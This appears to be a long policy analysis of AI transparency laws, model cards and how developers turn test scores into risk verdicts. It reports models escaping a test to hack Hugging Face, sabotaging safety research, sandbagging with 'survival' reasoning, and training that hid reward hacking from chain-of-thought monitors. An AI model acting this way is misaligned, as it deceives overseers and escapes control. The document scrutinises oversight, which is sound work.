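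A failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors shows why combinations of race and sex matter. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it had hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired were White secretaries, and the Black people were men who worked in the factories.

Mitchell and colleagues expected companies to withhold some information, conceding that a full account of the training data might "not be possible to provide in practice". Publishing a card was also voluntary. The cards have since changed a great deal. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, most of them about loss of control and misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

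### California's summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report when it releases the model or a substantially modified version. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their own safety frameworks.

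The act requires no figures except the release date. A large developer need not name its tests or say how many questions they contain. The legislators wrote in their findings at the start of the act that "[m]andatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers is required". The sections with legal force make reporting mandatory, but they set no standard format and only encourage developers to match industry best practice.

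A developer can comply by putting the information in a system card or model card. For companies that already published such cards, the act mostly required what they were already doing. A 200-page card or a few paragraphs can meet the requirement.

The subject matter is narrow too. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The act does not require a developer to disclose that a new model handles conversations about self-harm worse than the old one did.

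The act forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule probably protects readers better against wrong numbers than against vague judgements. If a developer published "952 of 1,000 requests refused" when its log showed 900, the state's Attorney General could prove the error from the log. "We consider the risk to be low" is much harder to disprove, so a cautious legal department may prefer to publish the judgement instead of the figure.

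California has not settled how much detail to expect in developers' safety frameworks. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues listed this among the choices the state faces as it puts the law into practice. They also wrote that California will need to make sure developers give the government enough information about serious incidents.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The act defines critical safety incidents as thefts of a model and losses of control that kill or injure someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer's monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, a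 break-in that hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage is reportable only if the model also deceived its developer in that way.

California also passed laws in 2026 on independent audits and assessments of AI. The governor's office describes their standards as the first of their kind in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The standards could matter for SB 53, which requires large developers to summarise how far third parties took part in their tests. Readers learn little from that summary unless they know what counts as an independent assessment.

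### New York's amended act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. The text published by the New York State Senate repeals the first version and replaces it with a new article.

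Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the new article, like California's act, requires a transparency report before or at the release of a frontier model. Companies that only license, host or build on other developers' models are exempt. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, large developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and the public cannot obtain these summaries through records requests. The wording that the article shares with California's act does not require a test figure.

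New York does more than California to show which developers are covered. From January 2027, the state's new office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement or to correct false information in one (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). New York City has no such list for its hiring audits, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

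Under the state's act, people will notice if a well-known developer is missing from the list. But the list won't resolve every case, because coverage also depends on how much computing power a developer used for training, which companies often keep secret.

The act also has a section on rulemaking authority. The office might use it as the city's consumer agency did with the hiring law, when the agency turned "a summary of the results" into a required list of counts, rates and ratios.

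### The European code of practice

In the European Union, the regulator receives much more information than the public does. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Most large developers signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

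A signatory must send the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each such model. The report must describe the tests and their results, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more. The signatory must publish a summarised version only so far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. That version must give high-level descriptions of the results but need not include numerical results, and the signatory may remove commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken its safeguards.

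The five samples are record-level data, which no American regulator receives routinely under the two state laws. They let an official see what the test looks like and whether the grading is sensible, but they are too few to confirm the failure rate, so an official who wants to do that has to ask for the rest. If a chatbot fails 4.8% of the time, as in the invented refusal test with 48 failures in 1,000, five random samples have a 78% chance of containing no failures.

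### Training data

California and the EU also require developers to disclose what they trained their models on. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required documentation on the training data of any generative AI system released since 2022. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers a dozen items, including the sources or owners of the data, whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information, and the number of data points, which a developer may give as a general range.

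Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic responded mostly by describing the kinds of sources they use, including public web pages, licensed data and material from users. A novelist or a news site cannot learn from such a description whether a particular book or article was in the training data.

xAI sued to block the law at the end of December 2025. It argued that the law would make it give up trade secrets and would compel it to speak, in breach of the Constitution. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, on the ground that xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. That ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

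The EU's template for public summaries, which the Commission issued in July 2025, is more specific. Developers must name the large public datasets they used. For data they collected from the web themselves, they must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish.

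The owner of a website can look up its name in a list of domains, but not in the Californian summary. A missing name is weak evidence that the developer did not collect text from the site, though. If a developer collected text from five million domains, it would list 500,000 and leave out the other 4.5 million, including most small sites. The list also does not show how much text came from each domain.

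Developers give the total size of their training data only in broad bands. For text, the middle band runs from one billion to ten trillion *tokens* (the word fragments that models process), a 10,000-fold range. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model, published voluntarily, had given the percentage of training data from each source.

| Rule | What the public receives | What only the regulator receives | Figures required in the public version |
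|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Summaries of the risks from internal use | No test figure |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same | No test figure |
| EU code of practice | A summarised report, where necessary | The full report, with results and sample outputs | No test figure |
| California AB 2013 | A high-level summary of datasets | Nothing | Number of data points, as a range if the developer prefers |
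| EU training-data template | Large public datasets and the top web domains by name | Nothing | Size of the data in broad bands |

### A checklist for test reports

These laws set no minimum for reporting a test, so researchers have proposed one. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society, and drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A high score means that a developer described its test well, though the test itself may still be poor.

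Some items on the checklist are simple, such as the number of questions, the exact model version and how graders marked the answers. Others can change what a score means, such as whether the model's safeguards were on during the test. A model that refuses dangerous questions scores low on a test of dangerous knowledge, but a user who gets around the refusals can still reach that knowledge. A developer that tested only the protected version could publish an accurate low score that misled readers about the danger.

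The checklist also covers *elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting the best performance out of a model, for example by giving it tools, better instructions or several attempts. Other items are how human experts did on the same questions, what result would have made the developer change its conclusion, and whether the developer wrote this down before the test. Where details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body and publish a statement from that body.

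### Three model reports from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three model reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of them graded each item separately, then all three settled the disagreements. They sent their grades to the companies for comment. All three researchers had helped write the checklist, so they had an interest in showing that developers need it. The developers had not seen the checklist when they wrote their reports.

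The study found that, across the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reports, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one test. The best-documented test in OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's and 5 of 19 for Google's. Another test in OpenAI's report met only 8 of 22.

None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. No developer printed an example question from its benchmarks, fully described its elicitation, or stated concretely what evidence would overturn its conclusion. These reports were among the most detailed of the time, and some other companies had published nothing comparable for their main models.

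#### A test format that hid an improvement

In the o3 report, OpenAI gave results on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at this. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question.

After the o3 report came out, SecureBio, which made the test, recommended a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer and no wrong ones. On that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably reached its ceiling, where scores no longer separate a good model from a better one. OpenAI's figures were accurate, and it stated which format it had used. It had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, which may account for part of the difference in scores.

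A reader of the published 59% who didn't know about the second format could not see the gain. Raw metrics generally have this limit, because a reader can recompute a percentage from its count but can't understand it without knowing how hard the questions were.

#### Missing comparisons

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and reported moderate improvements. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores on the same six tests and found that the model did better than the experts on three and was within the plausible margin of error on the other three. That comparison is much more useful for judging whether the model could help an amateur, though it is inexact because the experts answered a harder format than the model did on one of the tests.

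Google also did better than OpenAI and Anthropic because it alone printed confidence intervals, the range within which the true score probably lies, for its results on the virology test.

Confidence intervals matter most for small tests. Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. On a test that size, each answer changes the score by about three percentage points, and a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points in either direction. Anthropic said the questions covered knowledge of biological weapons and the steps needed to make them, but gave no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. Reed and colleagues suggest printing one example, with the dangerous parts removed if necessary.

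### Late cards and corrected numbers

Some of the reporting in 2025 was late as well as thin. Kahn and Nolan report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google published a card for the model weeks after releasing it, and that an AI governance expert called the card "meager". The fuller report that Reed and colleagues graded appeared at the end of June. SB 53 now requires a developer to publish its transparency report no later than the model's release.

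Published numbers can be wrong, and readers benefit if the developer shows the correction. On September 2, 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a note to the list of changes at the front of its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The note said it had replaced incorrect figures for a test in which a coding assistant faces impossible tasks. Anthropic had published the correct figures on August 5 in a supplement for a later model, so the two documents disagreed for four weeks. Anyone who opened the card could see this from the list of changes.

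The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates whole companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, on subjects from training data and computing power to testing and effects on society. The average score fell from 58 in May 2024 to about 41 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and both xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be because the researchers made the indicators stricter between the two editions. The total also combines very different subjects, so a company can earn points for licences and usage policies and still publish nothing about dangerous capabilities.

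### Regressions under a reassuring headline

A long system card can contain the bad news and still leave most readers with a favourable impression. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes such a case. Simula compared Anthropic's card for the two 2026 models with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

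According to the card, the UK's AI security institute found that Claude Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its own behaviour. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model handled self-harm risks less well. Anthropic disclosed all of this, but Simula's researchers objected that it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. They called this the clearest sign that the company presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

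This complaint is about order and wording. Simula could make it only because Anthropic published an outside tester's findings. A summary that left out the decline on self-harm would probably have satisfied SB 53, because that risk falls outside the act's definition of catastrophe.

The "seven times" figure also needs a baseline rate, but Simula's own published summary gives only the ratio. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% of tasks and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold, but they would call for very different responses.

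Simula's researchers found other problems that a reader could not have noticed from one card. Several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results depended on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that the company does not offer to customers, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. Anthropic had also stopped disclosing some details about *contamination*, which occurs when test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its scores.

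It had also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. An outsider who reruns a test on the public model could therefore get a lower score than the one in the card and not know why.

Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and comparable safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It rated Anthropic above both for comparing its models with those of other companies and for disclosing contamination, though Anthropic's greater disclosure also gave critics the most material to criticize.

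### Splitting a figure: Gemini 4 Argon

In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google itself split a figure and found that the favourable half was misleading. The case concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in training by a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, it might write a program that recognises the checker's test cases and returns the expected answers. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it partly to catch such shortcuts.

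To estimate what happens when training also acts on the written reasoning, Google analysed a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage, which gives the following changes during training.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
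| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased. If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start had become 126 by the end. The number that the reasoning did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number that it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% fall in the wording is far larger than this 10% fall, perhaps because the reasoning still referred to many of the shortcuts but in fewer or vaguer words.

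Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that training on the reasoning taught the model not to mention hacking. This is one comparison between small runs, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a production model.

Google published the figures though it apparently had no legal duty to do so. SB 53 covers assessments of the frontier models that a developer releases, and this run had not produced one. A developer that wanted to reassure readers could have printed only the 61%, which would have been accurate.

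## How test results become a verdict on risk

Once a developer has a model's test scores, it still has to decide whether the model is too dangerous to release without more protection. Most large developers do this by comparing the model with a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety policy.

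A developer takes about six steps to get from test scores to the conclusion "below the threshold". If its report leaves one out, readers have to take every later step on trust.

| Step | What the developer decides | What it must publish for the next step to be checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | How the model could contribute to a catastrophe | The chain of events, and what the model would have to do at each point |
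| Capability threshold | How much of that ability is too much | A definition precise enough that two readers would apply it alike |
| Test | Which tasks stand in for the ability | Sample tasks, their number, and the score that would count as reaching the threshold |
| Human baseline | Whose performance to compare with the model's | Who the people were, how many took part, and whether the figure is a typical score or a top one |
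| Allowance for untapped ability | How much better the model might do with more effort | The tools, the number of attempts, the treatment of refusals and any margin added |
| Expert judgement | What to conclude where the tests leave doubt | The question the experts answered and the full spread of their answers |

### Tests that can only rule a danger out

The early steps are fairly easy to follow in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which accompanied a coding model in February. OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws in software, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes the existing bottlenecks to scaling such attacks.

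OpenAI then picked a test for each skill. In professional "capture the flag" puzzles, the model has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. CVE-Bench measures how consistently the model can exploit real flaws in web applications. Cyber Range is a set of simulated networks that the model has to attack from beginning to end.

All three tests are easier than a real attack on a well-defended target. For instance, no defenders monitor the simulated networks, and web applications are only one kind of software. A model that fails these tests almost certainly can't carry out the harder attack, so a low score is good evidence that the model is below the threshold. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model is above it, and OpenAI calls success on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

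Tests of this kind can therefore rule out the danger only while models fail them. When a model scores near the top, the test is *saturated*. The developer can then write a harder test, treat the model as if it had reached the threshold, or rely on other evidence. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High after it passed all three of the company's tests, but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High.

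But OpenAI's written explanation gives no pass marks, and the change of verdict may have depended on a small difference in scores. The company says the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, lacked the necessary consistency. That model scored 87% on CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, and the new one scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, or 102 attempts, so the difference is about three attempts and could easily be due to chance. The Cyber Range results improved much more, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12, and OpenAI may have given them more weight. With the pass marks, a reader could work out which test changed the verdict.

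OpenAI listed its Cyber Range results scenario by scenario, which allows some checking. It gives GPT-5.2 Thinking a pass rate of 47%, or 7 out of 15, but the table has only dashes for four scenarios. The model passed 7 of the other 11, or 64%. OpenAI also writes that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the only earlier model to solve any of the three scenarios that GPT-5.3-Codex failed, but the table shows GPT-5.2-Codex as the one that did.

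### Comparisons with people

A score of 45% means little unless the reader knows how people do on the same questions, and the human baseline can be set in several ways. For a 108-question test of laboratory problem-solving, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates. The median scientist scored 42%, and the group's consensus answers scored 54%. A model that scored 48% would beat the median scientist but not the consensus. OpenAI's models fell short of both. For a virology test, OpenAI used the median expert's score, 22.1%. For a third test, it used the 80th percentile of 12 experts, 36.4%, which is roughly the score of the third-best expert. Because OpenAI says which figure it used each time, a reader can see that "expert level" is a higher standard on some tests than on others.

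Some tests measure people directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, includes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The first group's plans scored 25% on average and the second group's scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, or about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times, or a score of 70%.

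The second group's score could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 76%, which gives a multiple between 2.0 and 3.0. The trial therefore can't show whether the model is above or below the threshold of 2.8. The multiple also has a ceiling, because nobody can score more than 100%. If the group without the model had averaged above 36%, no model could have reached 2.8, however dangerous it was. Anthropic gave the model, Claude Opus 4, its stronger safeguards anyway, so the uncertainty made little difference in this case. But the company printed the same result in the column for the newer Claude Opus 4.6, with a note that it had not repeated the trial.

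### Ability that a test misses

Scores depend on how hard the testers try. If a model solves a problem in a share *p* of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts will score 10% if it gets one attempt, 72% if it gets 12, and 81% if it gets 16. OpenAI used a different one of these attempt counts for each of its three cyber tests. There are reasons to vary the count, because an attacker can often keep trying, but not when each attempt is likely to be noticed. As a result, percentages from different tests can't be compared directly.

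How developers run a test can greatly change the score. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then revised it to about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts instead of one. When other researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking skills, but the company's own tests had not shown that.

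Refusals can lower a score too. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30% of the questions, while GPT-5.2-Codex did so for 0.1%. OpenAI counts such answers as correct when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is the cautious choice. The published scores evidently count them as wrong, because OpenAI cites the refusals to explain an apparent dip in GPT-5.2 Thinking's performance. A model that answered half the questions correctly and refused 30% would score 50% in the chart but 80% when OpenAI checks it against the threshold. Readers can correct for this only because OpenAI published the test's refusal rates.

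A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on biology and chemistry questions. In some cases its written reasoning included "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Giving the model extra attempts and better tools doesn't correct for sandbagging, so a developer has to estimate the effect separately or argue that it is small.

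### Scores without an argument

The spring 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues graded contained many scores but little reasoning connecting them to a verdict. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, an ability that would have crossed its High threshold. It published four biology tests of o3, which nearly saturated one and matched or beat the human experts on the others. These results look more like evidence for a dangerous ability than against it. OpenAI nevertheless placed o3 below the threshold, without explaining why or naming a score that would have put it above.

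Google published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded, without giving a pass mark, that the model did not "consistently or completely" help with the hardest stages of making a weapon. OpenAI said that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional capture-the-flag hacking puzzles, although its Deep Research agent had solved 70% of them.

Readers of these reports could check the numbers but not the conclusions, because none of the three developers stated what result would have reversed its verdict. The STREAM checklist calls for such a statement. Without one, OpenAI could have printed the same verdict if o3 had scored ten points higher on every test. A verdict published without scores has the same defect, since no possible result would contradict it.

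OpenAI's 2026 card was better in this respect. It named the three skills, tied a test to each, and in effect counted any model that passed all three as High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed them, and the verdict changed to High.

### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's February report shows what can happen when a developer runs out of tests. One of its threat models covers AI that automates research and development (R&D). Anthropic fears that such systems could speed up technical progress enough to shift power abruptly within and between countries, or that AI with dangerous goals could escape human control. It judged the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, to be "very low".

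In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic sets the threshold at a model that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. For Opus 4.6, it argued only about full automation, based on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. This is a sensible test for ruling out full automation, because a model that can't replace the most junior researcher can't replace the whole team. It works less well for ruling out dramatic acceleration, which might not require replacing anyone.

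| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 | Does it rule out an entry-level replacement? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems from a public benchmark | 21.24 of 45 solved on average | Unclear, since the report sets no pass mark |
| First internal set of research tasks | At or near the top on most tasks | No, it is saturated |
| Second internal set of research tasks | 0.613, against a rule-out threshold of 0.6 | No, the model is above the threshold |
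| Pace of improvement across models | Fairly steady, with "low confidence" | Only indirectly |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | "None of the participants believed" that the model met the threshold | Yes, if the survey is sound |

Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to show the model's limits with concrete tests. Its verdict therefore rested mainly on the survey.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed this part of the report at Anthropic's invitation. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey, in which staff had to say whether modest improvements to the surrounding software could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was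 40%, which is not very low, would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was one in a thousand. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 employees first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them by direct message and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be true, but Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so it would have missed anyone among the other 11 who had misread the question in the opposite direction. METR also thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a form. It saw no sign of strong pressure here, though it had only summaries of the exchanges.

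One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" but still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR more accurately reported that one participant had not answered directly and that the other 15 had put the chance below 50%, some of them only after the follow-up.

The survey's framing leaned the same way. Its title mentioned Anthropic's next tier of safeguards, and the company told staff in the opening line that it would use the survey to rule that tier in or out. The table with the key question covered abilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered these problems minor, along with the small sample. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all given the same clear answer, as many as one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed.

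The staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. These estimates bear on the other half of Anthropic's threshold, dramatic acceleration, but the company presented them as more modest than earlier ones and did not say what figure would be a concern. METR doubts that people can judge such effects accurately, and their errors could go in either direction. It thought Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research enormously without full automation, for example in a company where AI does all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only choose the direction.

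Anthropic's wording also became more confident as its argument went on. It first wrote that the model's limits were enough to consider the risk "low for the time being". Two pages later, it cited the same limits and called the risk "very low". METR marked itself "uncertain" about the first claim and agreed with the second.

#### What METR could see

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would "likely disagree" if it had only Anthropic's evidence. But it had tested the model itself, and in the months after the model's release nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. This is reasonable evidence about the model, but months of public use can't have supported the decision to release it. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right in February,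 but it was poorly supported.

An outsider with only the public documents could have found part of the problem, because Anthropic had mentioned the five different answers in the system card for Opus 4.6, though it left them out of the survey result in the risk report. Anthropic shared the missing answer, the survey's title and its leading question privately with METR, along with an internal review of the report and results from monitoring the pace of its research. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep this material from the public.

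Anthropic also had the right to block publication of the review and to remove sensitive details, because the two organisations had a non-disclosure agreement and were still piloting the arrangement. It did neither. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if none had appeared. Still, a reviewer who knows that the company can block the result may soften it in advance, and METR wants future vetoes to be limited to redactions.

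METR finished two versions on April 27. The second leaves out the complaint about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. It rates the evidence on the survey as adequately presented and describes the original problem in an appendix. METR recommends that readers start with the first version.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

The card for GPT-5.3-Codex also led to the first public dispute about whether a developer had broken SB 53 by ignoring its own threshold. OpenAI classed the model as High for hacking and added protections against misuse by customers, such as automatic monitoring and identity checks for people who often use the riskier features. But its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities, also called for safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its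 abilities.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it did not need them. In the card, it had called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined High hacking ability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

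Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked autonomy, and it admitted in the card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this. It named one substitute, the benchmark TerminalBench, but gave no score or cut-off for it there.

The other evidence in the card is mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it completed none of the scenarios in a test of multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* says the model often made partial progress but could not keep its reasoning coherent across stages or adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. These results support OpenAI. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard hacking tasks over tens of hours and more than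 50 million tokens, and OpenAI itself wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing long tasks unaided.

OpenAI handled uncertainty in two ways within one document. It treated the model as having reached the hacking threshold because it could not rule that out. But it treated the model as below the autonomy threshold, which it had not yet defined, because it could not show that the model had reached it. None of this settles whether the model was autonomous enough to need the safeguards.

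#### What came of the complaint

The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has announced no finding on the February complaint. In May, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to meet the state's requirements and promised in it to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

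By September, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The Midas Project now counted at least three violations in 2026, each of which could cost OpenAI up to $1 million. OpenAI said again that it was confident it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for hacking, the highest level. The Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no category for loss of control, so readers had neither scores nor a verdict on that risk.

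This allegation is simpler than the one in February because the promise was specific enough to check. A reader can search the system cards for the tiers and see that they are missing, without having to interpret "in conjunction with" or decide what autonomy means.

In November the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face in July. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control while it ignored signs that they were escaping, and that it broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI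 told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major lab has found, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

That attack doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, because the agents involved ran on experimental models. But the February verdict relied partly on internal monitoring, which OpenAI said suggested a "low propensity for misalignment". If the state is right that OpenAI learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face reported it, such monitoring can miss a lot.

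### Verdicts after the tests run out

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, covered events up to July 15. The company raised its rating of the risk that a misaligned model would do serious damage in a high-stakes setting from "very low but not negligible" in February to "low". It thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", however. Readers can't tell how much more worried the company had become unless each phrase has a probability attached.

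The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, can request an outside review of these reports but had not done so for this one. METR's review of the previous report found a missing answer that readers of the published version could not have noticed.

Formal tests played a smaller part in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which followed the August report. The model had saturated many of the tests for biological weapons and automated research, so the company relied more on experts who tried to misuse the model, trials with human participants, tabletop exercises and surveys. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not close to automating research. It also concluded that the model fell short of the higher of two biological thresholds, because it still made too many mistakes that are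 hard to catch. Anthropic was less sure of the biological conclusion and applied strong safeguards in that area regardless. The biological verdict therefore matters less, since the public gets the same protection either way.

In the same card, Anthropic assessed whether a version of the model without its usual refusals could run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. The model saturated the test, but the threshold also requires evidence that it can build relationships and change people's beliefs without their knowledge. Anthropic had not tested that on real people and concluded that the model had not "conclusively surpassed" the threshold. In February, OpenAI had similar doubts about GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability but classed that model as High.

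## Company accounts: adjusted profits and combined business lines

AI developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so a reader who doubts a verdict has no standard result to compare it with. A US listed company may also publish a profit figure of its own design, but it must publish the most comparable figure under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard US accounting rules, and show investors the adjustments between the two.

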